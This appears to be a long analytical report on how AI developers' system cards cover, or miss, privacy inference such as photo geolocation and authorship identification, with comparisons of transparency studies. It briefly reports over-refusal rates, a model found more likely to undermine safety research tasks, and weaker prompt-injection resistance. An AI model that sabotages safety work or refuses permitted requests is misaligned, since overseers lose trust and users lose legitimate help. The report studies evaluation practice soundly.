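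The easier tests are no longer informative for the best models. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a review on LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded properly to 99.78 percent of rule-breaking requests, and considers the over-refusal rate the real test now. That rate was 0.23 percent, up from 0.05 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, Anthropic added harder safeguard tests for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI had already made a similar change with ChatGPT agent, when it introduced tests using longer conversations that resemble real use. It used them again in the *GPT-5* system card, where it announced that it would soon stop publishing results from the older set of tests.

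Refusal tests and capability tests can also use different reasoning settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says the company runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most use happens there, and its capability tests at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but if a topic has only a refusal test, nobody has measured what the model can do at the highest setting.

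### What the cards report on privacy, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI discussed privacy inference in its 2023 card for GPT-4, although it did not use that term. In one example, the model linked a Rutgers University email address to a phone number with a New Jersey area code and explained how it had made the connection. OpenAI warned that someone could combine such skills with outside data to try to identify people. It also listed precautions, such as training the model to reject these requests and removing personal information from the training data where feasible. OpenAI demonstrated the ability but did not give a score that could be compared with a later model's.

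OpenAI went further later that year with GPT-4V, the version that could read images. *GPT-4V Safety Study Uncovers Visual Jailbreaks and Privacy Dangers*, a blog post by Bronsdon for the company Galileo, lists identifying people and locating photos among the threats in the card. For locations, OpenAI ran a capability test, using public datasets to measure whether the model could recognize broad locations, such as the city where someone had taken a photo. The model usually couldn't get more precise than the city, so a stalker would have had trouble finding an exact address with the model alone.

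OpenAI relied on refusals to keep GPT-4V from identifying people in photos. It tested the model on photos of public figures and private individuals, and reported that it could get the model to refuse more than 98 percent of requests to identify them and bring its accuracy down to zero. That accuracy figure reflects the refusals and doesn't measure how many faces the model could have recognized.

By February 2025, the concern was what a model could find on the web. In the deep research system card, OpenAI explains that a person's addresses, phone numbers, past activities and family relationships are often scattered across many sites, which may each reveal little but together can give an "unexpectedly comprehensive view" of their life. OpenAI recognized that a tool built to collect and connect information could assemble such a view of a private person. It updated its rules on personal data,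 trained the model on them, added a blocklist, monitored for abuse and had outside testers look at privacy.

OpenAI then tested whether the model followed those rules, using 55 prompts written by people and 200 generated by a computer. The released version scored 0.96 on the first set and 0.98 on the second. A version labeled "rails free", presumably one without the added protections, scored 0.69 and 0.78. If every prompt counted equally, the protections cut failures from about 17 to 2 on the first set and from 44 to 4 on the second.

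That improvement is good evidence that the protections worked on requests like these, but it doesn't measure how much deep research could find out about someone. When the version without protections broke the rules, it might have produced a complete and accurate profile, or it might have confidently listed facts about a different person with the same name. Both would presumably count as failures. To measure the ability, OpenAI could have recruited volunteers, asked the model to profile them, counted the correct facts, and compared the result with what a person could find with a search engine in the same time. The privacy section reports no such test.

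In the deep research system card, OpenAI used PersonQA, a set of questions covering 18 categories of facts about people, to measure how often the model makes things up. Deep research answered 86 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for GPT-4o, and some of the answers marked wrong were correct because the test's reference answers were out of date. The results show better accuracy, as OpenAI says, but they also suggest that deep research was much better than GPT-4o at finding facts about named people. However, the one example OpenAI gives is about a well-known person's children, and the test doesn't show whether the model could identify an anonymous person, because the questions already include the name.

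In Anthropic's 2026 cards, the closest category to privacy misuse is tracking and surveillance. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its long test conversations in this category to keep up with new threats and tactics, and found that the model did about as well overall as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Long conversations suit the subject because someone might begin with a general question about phone location settings and only later mention an ex-partner's phone. These tests still measure whether the model refuses, as do the ones Anthropic ran on Claude Fable 5.1.

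OpenAI says it filtered GPT-6 Astra's training data to reduce personal information. This should limit how many private facts the model has memorized. It offers little protection against privacy inference, because the user supplies the anonymous text or photo, and the model can reason about it or search the web for more information.

Google's recent privacy testing is harder to judge. Mowshowitz sums up the safety, tone and refusal scores in the short Gemini 4 Argon card as "number is better", and his review's outline of the card lists no separate privacy result. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its cards, dates the current version of the Argon card to October 13, 2026.

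The Grok 4.20 card does not contain the words privacy, surveillance, deanonymization, authorship, stylometry (the study of writing style, often to identify an author) or geolocation. Some of xAI's several thousand forbidden requests may concern privacy, but xAI gives only an overall rate.

The table classifies this material. Its entries for the long 2026 documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are examples, and those documents may contain other privacy tests.

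| Model and date | Privacy material | Type |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Linking an email address to a phone number; precautions | Demonstration and policy statement |
| GPT-4V, September 2023 | Naming the city in a photo | Capability test |
| GPT-4V, September 2023 | Identifying people in photos | Refusal test |
| Deep research, February 2025 | 255 prompts on personal data | Refusal test |
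| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | None of the six search terms | Nothing specific to privacy |
| Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Long conversations on tracking and surveillance | Refusal test |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Filtering of personal information from training data | Policy statement |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | General safety and refusal scores | No separate privacy result in Mowshowitz's outline of the short card |

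The only capability test in the table is from 2023, and the model it tested could usually identify a location no more precisely than the city. Models have improved a lot since then, so OpenAI's reassurance about exact addresses is out of date.

Anyone repeating this search should try several terms for the same thing. OpenAI's deep research results are under "personal data", while Anthropic uses "tracking and surveillance", so a search for "deanonymization" alone could miss both. A search for "privacy" might also return irrelevant passages, such as a paragraph about how the company stores customers' chats.

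### Why refusal tests miss privacy inference

Suppose someone pastes anonymous writing into a chatbot and asks who probably wrote it. The user could be a historian with an unsigned pamphlet, an editor who suspects plagiarism, or a manager looking for the employee who complained about the company. All three could send the same request, which contains no threat and asks for nothing obviously illegal.

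A refusal test is likely to miss this at the first step, when the developer chooses the prompts. Staff usually start from the rules and write requests that break them. OpenAI has long trained its models to refuse to give out a private person's home address, even when it is available online, so a request for an address is an obvious prompt to include. A rule against working out who wrote something would be much harder to write, because it would also cover literary scholarship. xAI trains Grok to refuse requests that show "a clear intent to violate the law", but the question about the blog posts shows no such intent.

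The grader may also miss the harm. It checks the reply against the developer's policy, and a polite, well-reasoned guess at an author's name could easily pass as safe. The guess is harmful because the writer wanted to stay anonymous and the person asking meant to punish them, but neither fact is in the conversation. The same problem arises with photos, where a street name that is harmless in a reply about a holiday picture is dangerous if someone posted the picture from a women's shelter.

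Over-refusal tests can increase privacy risk. If a developer includes a question about who wrote an old poem among its harmless requests, a model that declines loses points. Training on such examples would teach the model to help with authorship questions generally. That may be right for most users, but the developer can then improve its score while making the model more willing to unmask people.

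Tests that look at a whole conversation can catch some of these cases. OpenAI gave Astra conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is usually clear only from the conversation as a whole. It also tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. A developer could write similar conversations about stalking, where the user first complains about an ex-partner and then uploads a photo of an apartment window. Anthropic's tracking and surveillance tests may already include some. Such conversations would help with careless stalkers, but a careful one would upload the photo in a new chat without mentioning the ex-partner.

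Safeguards outside the model may not cover privacy and other everyday misuse either. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2's strong safeguards against misuse as covering cybersecurity and biology. The model's training may still lead it to refuse a request to find someone, but then the developer is relying on the behavior that refusal tests are supposed to measure.

### The case for leaving it out

The best practical reason for leaving privacy inference out is that staff have limited time. Google DeepMind's index lists 16 Gemini cards that the company published or updated between January and early November 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page shows a similar pace, with a separate card for GPT-6 Cyber and addenda for several updates to the GPT-6 models. Staff have to design, run and check every new test, often in the last weeks before a release, and the list of things a general-purpose model might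 do has no natural end. Time spent testing author identification may reduce the time left for biology tests.

But a basic test would take little work, since it needs no laboratory or panel of virologists. OpenAI ran one for cities in 2023 using existing datasets. A good test would take more work, because a model may have memorized famous texts and published photos. The tester would need fresh material from consenting participants and would have to let the model search the web, as a real stalker could. That is still much less work than Anthropic's biology exercise with 32 participants. A developer could also run the test only when a model's reasoning, vision or search tools had clearly improved.

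Severity is a stronger reason, at least for the safety frameworks, whose criteria mostly exclude privacy inference. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which covers its Frontier Safety Framework tests, describes how staff looked for ways the model could help someone cause harm with weapons "at a severe scale". They set priorities using estimates of that harm, which they admitted were highly uncertain. This method rightly ranks causing a pandemic far above identifying any number of anonymous bloggers.

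The same argument doesn't work for the everyday part of the card. Developers test for fraud and harassment, which don't usually kill thousands of people either. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) sets its threshold at abuse that might lead to "serious injury to people, property or national security interests". Helping a violent ex-partner find out where someone lives clearly meets that threshold. Harm to one person at a time is still serious when hundreds of millions of people can use the tool, even if only a tiny share would misuse it.

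Developers can also point out that none of this is new. People already use reverse image search, people-finder websites and private investigators, and online hobbyists locate photos for fun. If a model only does what a search engine does, testing it reveals little about added risk. This may have been a good argument for GPT-4V, which usually couldn't locate a photo more precisely than the city.

The argument that older tools are just as good is weaker for a model that can search and reason for many steps. OpenAI wrote in the deep research card that the tool could introduce "novel risks" by making public information easier to assemble. The facts were already online, but the effort of putting them together had protected people, and a tool that removes that effort removes much of the protection. To find out whether a particular model does this, evaluators need to measure its uplift over older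 tools rather than assume there is none.

A developer might also worry about advertising the ability. If a company announced that its model could name the author of an anonymous post 60 percent of the time, some people would try it who would not otherwise have thought of it. Publishing the test prompts would make this worse. But an overall score reveals much less, and users can discover the ability by asking the model. The people most at risk, such as whistleblowers and people hiding from an abuser, would probably benefit from knowing about it, because they could then reword what they write or stop posting photos taken from their windows.

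It is less clear what the company should do about a high score. Refusing every question about authorship or location would frustrate historians, journalists and people sorting old family photos, and a determined stalker could switch to a model with fewer restrictions. Changing only its monitoring would be defensible, and a capability test would give the company some idea of the risk it was accepting.

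## What comparisons of published cards show

A reader can search one card for one capability in a few minutes, but finding out how common a gap is takes much longer because someone has to check many cards against the same list of risks. Several research groups have done this, but their lists differ so much that a company can rank near the top in one comparison and last in another.

### How a comparison finds a gap

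The researcher starts with a table that has a row for each risk and a column for each card. For each cell, a coder records whether the developer reports a test, how it ran the test and what it found. A second coder fills in some of the same cells without seeing the first coder's answers, to check how far the results depend on who does the coding. The researcher can then compare developers, or successive cards from one developer.

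Section headings are a poor guide to content because documents use different names for the same kind of information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and information about evaluation under 52.

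Notes published by the Future of Life Institute describe what eight companies report about their tests for dangerous capabilities. The table below covers three of the models and three of the risks. A card gets one point for reporting a test, one for describing the method and one for giving a result. The institute doesn't use this scoring, which is only an illustration.

| Risk | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 | Llama 4 |
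|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Hacking | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated AI research | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Meta mentions expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help with weapons but doesn't describe them, so it gets one point. It partly describes its method for testing hacking, and the institute lists no metrics for it. Neither Meta nor xAI mentions a test of automated AI research. Google ran one using five tasks from an existing benchmark, so Meta and xAI can't have skipped it just because no test existed.

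The totals are less useful than the individual scores. Llama 4 could also have scored 3 with one thorough test and two gaps, which would be a very different card. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a perfect score only because the list covers just three risks. Privacy inference is not among them, so the three totals would not change if none of these developers had tested it.

Two coders might well disagree about Llama 4's hacking score, because it is debatable whether Meta's brief account counts as a method. If they agreed on the other eight cells, their agreement would be 89 percent. High agreement can mean little when most cells are empty, because coders will often agree by chance. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and found no privacy evaluation in 154 of them, or 83 percent. Two coders who never opened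 the reports, but each marked a random 83 percent of them "nothing", would still agree about 72 percent of the time.

Researchers correct for chance agreement with measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Reuel and colleagues had two people code 140 cells from the release reports and got an alpha of 0.75, meaning that the coders disagreed a quarter as much as chance would predict. They also checked 250 cells from evaluations published after release. Across all 390 cells, the coders gave the same score 333 times and differed by more than one point only 15 times. The coding is reliable enough to support a finding as lopsided as 154 out of 186, but a difference of a few tenths of a point between two companies may mean very little.

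### Whose list of risks

The choice of categories matters more than the scoring. Reuel and colleagues took their categories from an academic taxonomy of social impacts: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Each report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for enough detail to understand the test fully. Only working conditions did worse than privacy, with nothing in 171 reports. Even sensitive content, the category developers covered most often, was missing from half the reports.

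The coders had a rule for cases in which a developer named one of these categories and said it had not tested for it. They found no such case in 186 reports, so readers had to notice every omission themselves.

Outside evaluations scored much higher for detail, averaging 2.64 against 0.77 for developers' own reporting. Part of that difference comes from how the researchers collected the material. They searched for outside studies of each category, so a study of bias was counted under bias and didn't receive a zero for leaving out privacy. Release reports were scored on all seven categories, whether or not the developer had tried to cover them. The outside studies may well be more rigorous, but the difference is smaller than the averages suggest.

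The researchers think that developers report little on privacy partly because reliable methods are lacking. That can't be the only reason, since their data include 162 privacy entries from outside evaluators. One of the ten people they interviewed at developers gave a simpler reason, that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

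Mamirov and colleagues built their list from the European Union's documentation rules and an earlier transparency index. They gave each item a weight, for a total of 100 points. Biological and other weapons of mass destruction are worth 5 points, hacking another 5, and "Privacy Risks" 2. A developer could therefore ignore privacy entirely and still score 98. (The paper gives the number of items as 23, but its table lists 36.)

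Three language models scored each item from web search results, and a majority vote decided the score. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3, so it is practical to repeat the scoring with every release. But majority voting can't remove errors that all three models share. If the search misses a passage on page 200 of a card, all three will probably mark the item as absent.

Other comparisons let each developer choose which risks to cover. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, most of which concern matters other than risk, such as training data, computing power and who uses the model. The indicators on risk include whether the company discloses the risks it considered, and whether it tested for risks before release and published the results. None names a particular risk, so a company that considered only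 four risks could apparently earn both points by listing them, testing for all four and publishing the results. The index fairly measures openness, but it cannot expose a risk that the company never considered.

The Future of Life Institute chose four severe risks: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, and AI systems that deceive people or pursue goals of their own. It found no mention of testing for 15 of the 32 combinations of model and risk. Twelve of those 15 involve three Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

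Two further studies don't list particular capabilities separately. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on criteria such as method, limitations and who the testers were. The average score was 0.86 out of 2. Process integrity, which covers how the testers were chosen and paid, scored lowest at 0.15. Four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so reporting varies even within one company.

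Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the policies behind the cards. They scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 percent. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, as airlines have had decades to develop these practices and AI companies have had only a few years.

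None of these six studies has an item for privacy inference.

| Study | What the researchers scored | Main result | Nearest item to privacy inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | 186 release reports, seven social impacts | No privacy evaluation in 154 | Memorized or leaked personal data |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Public documents for 50 models, 100 weighted points | A few large developers near 80, most below 60 | "Privacy Risks", 2 points |
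| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, 100 indicators | Average of 41 | The developer's own list of risks |
| Future of Life Institute | Eight models, four severe risks | No mention of testing in 15 of 32 cells | None |
| Staufer and colleagues | 20 evaluation reports, nine features | Average of 0.86 out of 2 | None |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks, 65 criteria | Median of 18 percent | Reasons for leaving out risks |

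The privacy category used by Reuel and colleagues comes closest to covering privacy inference, but it looks for tests of whether a model has memorized personal data and might leak it. It also mentions "inference attacks", which in this field usually means working out whether someone's record was in the training data. A developer could earn full marks with a careful test for leaks and never check whether the model could name an anonymous writer. The number of cards without a test of privacy inference is therefore probably higher than 154, because many of the other 32 reports may deal only with leaks.

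The choice of which items to score can also reverse a ranking. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the most transparent developers, at about 80 percent. Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, which tied it with the image company Midjourney for last place, and Reuel and colleagues gave it zero in all seven of their categories. The different lists of items could explain the gap. xAI publishes some tests on weapons, hacking and deception, which count for a lot in the first study, and apparently much less about its data, computing power and social effects. The studies may also have covered different Grok models, and automated scoring may have been generous.

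### Successive cards from one developer

Comparing a card with its predecessors can show that a developer has stopped reporting something. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply across the field after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had already reported these things, so difficulty is a poor excuse for stopping. One interviewee said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate, which comparing documents could not have revealed.

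Changes in an average are harder to interpret. In the same study, the average privacy score rose from zero for the 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.64 for the 11 released in the third. With so few releases, the average depends heavily on which companies published that quarter, so the rise probably doesn't mean that developers suddenly started paying attention to privacy.

The transparency index's averages are also hard to compare. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two figures don't show how much of the drop came from companies disclosing less, because the index itself changed. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Every company submitted a report in 2024, sometimes with information it had never published before, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves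 for six of the 13. Some of the drop did come from reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

A close reading of a few cards can find things that a large survey would miss. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It notes that Mythos 5 was worse than older versions in several respects. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. It was also worse at resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) and at handling risks of self-harm.

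Anthropic's card included all of this, so a coder checking for method and result would have given it full marks. Simula objects that the card gave the bad news little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. The criticism seems fair, though "seven times" is little guide to how serious the problem is without the underlying rates. The researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

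They also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test material during training. It still disclosed more on the subject than OpenAI or Google. Someone who only compared companies could therefore miss what Anthropic had dropped, so finding gaps also requires comparing each company's cards with its earlier ones.

### Length and coverage

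Recent cards range from 14 pages (Gemini 4 Argon, which has a separate, longer safety report) to 319 pages (Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5). Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards, totalling about 476,000 words, for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, a post in the newsletter Free Systems. At 250 words a minute, reading them all would take about 32 hours. The system cards in the collection averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. The newsletter has since put the main findings for 28 models from nine developers on a comparison site styled like trading cards, partly to help readers find gaps.

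The table shows how many pages of four models' cards the Future of Life Institute cites for each risk. These counts help check whether longer cards cover more risks.

| Risk | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 12 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Hacking | 15 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Automated AI research | 12 | 9 | 3 | None |
| Deception and misalignment | 65 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

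Some pages cover two risks, so the columns can't be added up. Both companies covered all four risks, Anthropic in about 100 pages and Google in nine, with some further detail in a separate technical report. Anthropic used many of the extra pages to describe tests that Google didn't report, such as examining the model's internal workings for signs of deception. The extra pages add depth on the same four risks. A 400-page card could still have no test of privacy inference, even though a good test can be described in a paragraph.

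Length may make gaps harder to see. A reader who finds nothing on a subject in a 14-page card can be fairly sure the card doesn't cover it, but in a 319-page card the test could be under another heading.

Long cards are also hard to compare because developers choose different tests. Campsie and colleagues point out that even when two developers report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions, tools or reasoning effort. A coder can record that both cards contain a result without being able to tell which model did better.

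### When the card describes a different model

A fully documented test may not apply to the model that people use. In December 2024, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 with a card showing that it scored worse on some tests than o1-preview, the version it replaced. Outsiders wondered whether the company had weakened the model. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that OpenAI had run the tests for its Preparedness Framework on an earlier checkpoint (a version saved during training), which was worse at following instructions. Roon said the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

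Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that this defeated the purpose of the card. Roon had defended the tests by saying they were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities. That defense fails because Roon had just said the tested version was less capable than the released one, and a stronger model might pass a hacking test that a weaker checkpoint fails.

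The mistake may not have mattered much for o1. OpenAI had rated it medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low risk for hacking and autonomy. Mowshowitz thought it could deserve a medium rating in more areas but would have been surprised by a high one. The bigger worry was that the same mistake could let a later model cross a serious threshold unnoticed.

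The episode is also a reason to be cautious about document comparisons. Even Mowshowitz finished a first draft before realizing that much of the card was about another version, and a coder working through dozens of cards would be less likely to notice. Staufer and colleagues gave the o1 card 0.89 out of 2, slightly above their average. The Future of Life Institute later took the sensible precaution of recording whether developers had run their final safety tests on the version they released. It noted this for four of the eight models.

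A second dispute concerned OpenAI's "Pro" models. In March 2026, Parv Mahajan and a coauthor argued in *the current sota model was released without safety evals* that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card. They wrote that it was probably the best model in the world for some biology and hacking tasks, but that the card published that day covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. They had found the problem by accident when they ran a biology benchmark, at a cost of $6,000, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The score was much higher, and they could find no published safety results to compare it with.

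Readers soon pointed out that the issue was older and less clear-cut. When OpenAI released o3-pro, it said that the model used "the same underlying model as o3" and referred people to the o3 card. Its GPT-5 card similarly describes the Pro version as the ordinary reasoning model with a setting that makes it work on an answer several times in parallel. Mahajan and the coauthor corrected their post to acknowledge that Pro was probably the same model with extra software around it, and that other people had noticed the missing cards before them. They also conceded that it was probably wrong to call Pro the best "model", and suggested "system" instead.

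The correction weakens their accusation but doesn't settle the argument. A commenter on the post guessed that OpenAI expects tests of the underlying model to cover anything built on it, including software that asks the same question many times and picks the best answer. That is right if the testers tried such software, but if they asked each question only once, they may have missed much of what Pro can do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had made the related point about o3-pro that the term "system card" exists because "the model isn't the only thing that matters".

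OpenAI's practice suggests that the difference between a Pro model and the ordinary version can matter. It tested GPT-5 Pro separately on biology, where the ordinary version was already near the High threshold. For GPT-5.4 Pro, Mahajan and a coauthor found no sign of such a test and could not tell whether OpenAI had run one privately.

Whether GPT-5.4 Pro counts as a coverage gap therefore depends on a rule the coder must choose in advance. Reuel and colleagues count models from one family that come out together as a single release. Under that rule, GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro would share one column, and the missing Pro results would not show. A separate column for every product would show them, but would also leave many empty cells for versions that barely differ. A reasonable compromise is to give a version its own column when the developer advertises it as more capable.

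### What a checklist cannot find

These studies score developers on how much they disclose, regardless of how good their tests are. Suppose one company spends six months studying whether its model can identify anonymous writers and publishes nothing. Another asks its model about ten famous novelists and describes the exercise in full. The second company gets the better score, although its test is almost worthless because those novelists' work was in the model's training data.

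Reuel and colleagues, Stelling and colleagues, and Staufer and colleagues all say that they score what is reported or promised, not how good it is. Reuel and colleagues argue that disclosure has to come first because nobody can judge the quality of a test without knowing what the testers did. That is a good reason to start with disclosure, but it doesn't make a high score evidence of safety. Reuel and colleagues also warn that publicizing gaps could encourage companies to do the minimum needed to fill them.

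A checklist finds only the gaps its creators thought of. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to present published test results, warns that its template reflects choices about what counts as a complete evaluation, and that these choices may become entrenched. If developers start writing their cards to satisfy a popular index, they become even less likely to test for capabilities it omits. Readers may also assume that a card with every item ticked has no gaps.

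A comparison can avoid this problem by scoring how a company looks for risks. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies explain why they exclude particular risks, and most don't. They also checked whether companies commit to searching for risks that nobody has identified yet, and most scored close to zero. A company that leaves out privacy inference can fail both criteria even if the scorer has never heard of that risk. However, the scores are based on written policies, and a company may search for new risks without having promised to, or promise to search and not do it.

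Researchers could also build the list from the cards, adding a row whenever a developer reports a test that isn't already there. OpenAI's 2023 test of whether GPT-4V could name the city in a photo would then have created a row for photo location, and every later card without such a test would have had a visible gap. This would take little work and make it harder for developers to drop a test unnoticed. It would not help with a capability that no developer has tested, because someone would first have to notice that capability in use.

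## Capabilities noticed by users and journalists after release

Once a model is public, people try it on whatever occurs to them, and some find abilities that its system card doesn't mention. Within a day of the release of OpenAI's o3, users noticed that it was good at working out where ordinary photos were taken. A year later, a journalist found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her as the author of her unpublished drafts. Neither discovery required special access, and anyone could compare these abilities with the system cards the companies had just published.

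### Photo locations and o3

OpenAI published the system card for o3 and o4-mini on April 16, 2025. The next day, TechCrunch's *The latest viral ChatGPT trend is doing reverse location search from photos* (2025) described people on X asking o3 where photos were taken. The model could crop, rotate and enlarge a photo, even a blurry one, and search the web. Users found that it could often work out the city, and sometimes the restaurant or bar, from small visual clues. TechCrunch warned that someone could use this to locate a stranger from an Instagram Story, and reported that OpenAI did not address the problem in its safety report.

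TechCrunch was right that the card contains no test of whether the models can work out where a photo was taken. Readers could mistake several of its other tests for one. OpenAI writes that it studied "the models' ability to identify people in photos", but the scores appear to measure how often the models refused. o3 scored 1.00 on ordinary requests and 0.95 on requests designed to trick it. The older o1 scored 0.77 on requests designed to trick it.

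A second test covers "ungrounded inference", which means drawing conclusions that the picture or text can't support. OpenAI's examples are asking what job a woman in a photo has, or which of several people is most dangerous. This test could not have caught the privacy risk of photo location, which arises because the picture does support the inference. For example, a model can recognize a city from its trams and shop signs.

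The card's other image tests include checks of whether the models refuse sexual and self-harm content and refuse to generate forbidden images. One test, part of the biological risk assessment, measured ability with 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI also asked outside testers to look for unsafe responses to images. They may have tried some location questions, but OpenAI published only a ranking of how safe the models seemed, so readers can't tell whether they did.

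In many of its tests for severe risks, OpenAI treated web search as contamination, because a model that looks up an answer hasn't shown that it can reason its way there, and it left browsing results out of several charts. Excluding search makes sense for a hacking puzzle with a published solution, but looking things up is a large part of the ability to find a place.

OpenAI had considered photo location before, since it tested GPT-4V on recognizing cities in 2023. Its reply to TechCrunch, which PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* reprints, lists "identifying locations in emergency response" among the benefits of the new models. OpenAI also said that it trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, had safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and monitored for abuse. The image safeguard protects people who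 appear in a photo, but it would do little to stop a model from locating someone who posts the view from their bedroom window.

TechCrunch also tried the same task on GPT-4o, an older model without o3's ability to reason through images. According to the Tom's Hardware article *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos*, GPT-4o gave the same correct answer "more often than not". GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so people may have had much of this ability for months before it went viral, although OpenAI had updated the model since then and the original version may have been worse. The date of a public discovery is therefore a poor guide to when an ability first appeared. o3 may also have added less risk than the excitement suggested, and testing both models before release would have shown whether it did.

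PetaPixel ran its own small test, using ChatGPT's "Reasoning" button and eight photos taken by its staff. PetaPixel doesn't name the model behind the button.

| Actual location | ChatGPT's error, if any | PetaPixel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prague | Chose a spot 12 minutes' walk away | Wrong |
| Hockey arena in Orono, Maine | None | Correct |
| Medellín, Colombia | None | Correct |
| Istanbul | Named the wrong district when pressed | Correct |
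| Slopes above Lake Inawashiro, Japan | None | Correct |
| Athens | Chose a park about a mile away | Almost |
| An island in Maine | Chose a harbor a couple of dozen miles away | Wrong |
| Birmingham, England | Suggested northern England, perhaps Manchester | Wrong |

PetaPixel gives ChatGPT a score of five out of eight, which counts "almost" as correct. ChatGPT got the country right all eight times and the city or local area six times, but the exact spot only two or three times. How precise the answer needs to be depends on the user. Knowing that a photo shows Istanbul may be enough for a journalist checking a news picture, while a stalker who already knows the city needs the street. Some of the photos were also easy to place. The goalie's jersey had "COLGATE" on it, and a sign behind the glass mentioned Bangor's airport.

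More usefully, PetaPixel found that ChatGPT gave several wrong answers with near certainty. It hedged about the English cemetery, but it picked the wrong courtyard in Prague without expressing any doubt.

### Kelsey Piper's drafts and Claude Opus 4.7

Whenever a large company releases a new model, the journalist Kelsey Piper gives the model some of her unpublished drafts and asks who wrote them. She reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that when she tried this with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it named her from 125 words of a political column about a foreign television series. She then tried other kinds of writing and gave the same texts to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

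| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political column, 125 words | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | Not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | Not reported |

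Piper took precautions against the obvious explanations. Claude couldn't have memorized the drafts, because she had never published them. She turned memory off and used incognito mode so that it wouldn't have her earlier chats. In case her account still identified her, a friend ran the tests on his own computer, and he got the same result. She got it again through the API, where the sender controls what information reaches the model.

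The different genres were meant to separate Piper's style from her usual subjects. This worked best for the film review, since she had never published one. The week before, the previous model, Opus 4.6, had firmly attributed the review to Elizabeth Sandifer. The contrast between the models' answers is probably the best evidence that something changed between the two versions. The other genres are weaker evidence because Piper has written about education, the subject of the progress report, and she concedes that her college essay mentions policy debate, which might have been a clue.

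Her prompt for the film review may have helped too. In it, she told Claude that the passage was part of a series of tests of how many words it needed to identify an author. This implies that Claude could recognize the author, which rules out nearly everyone. Someone trying to identify a stranger can use the same prompt, but the implication may then be false, and Claude may name the wrong writer.

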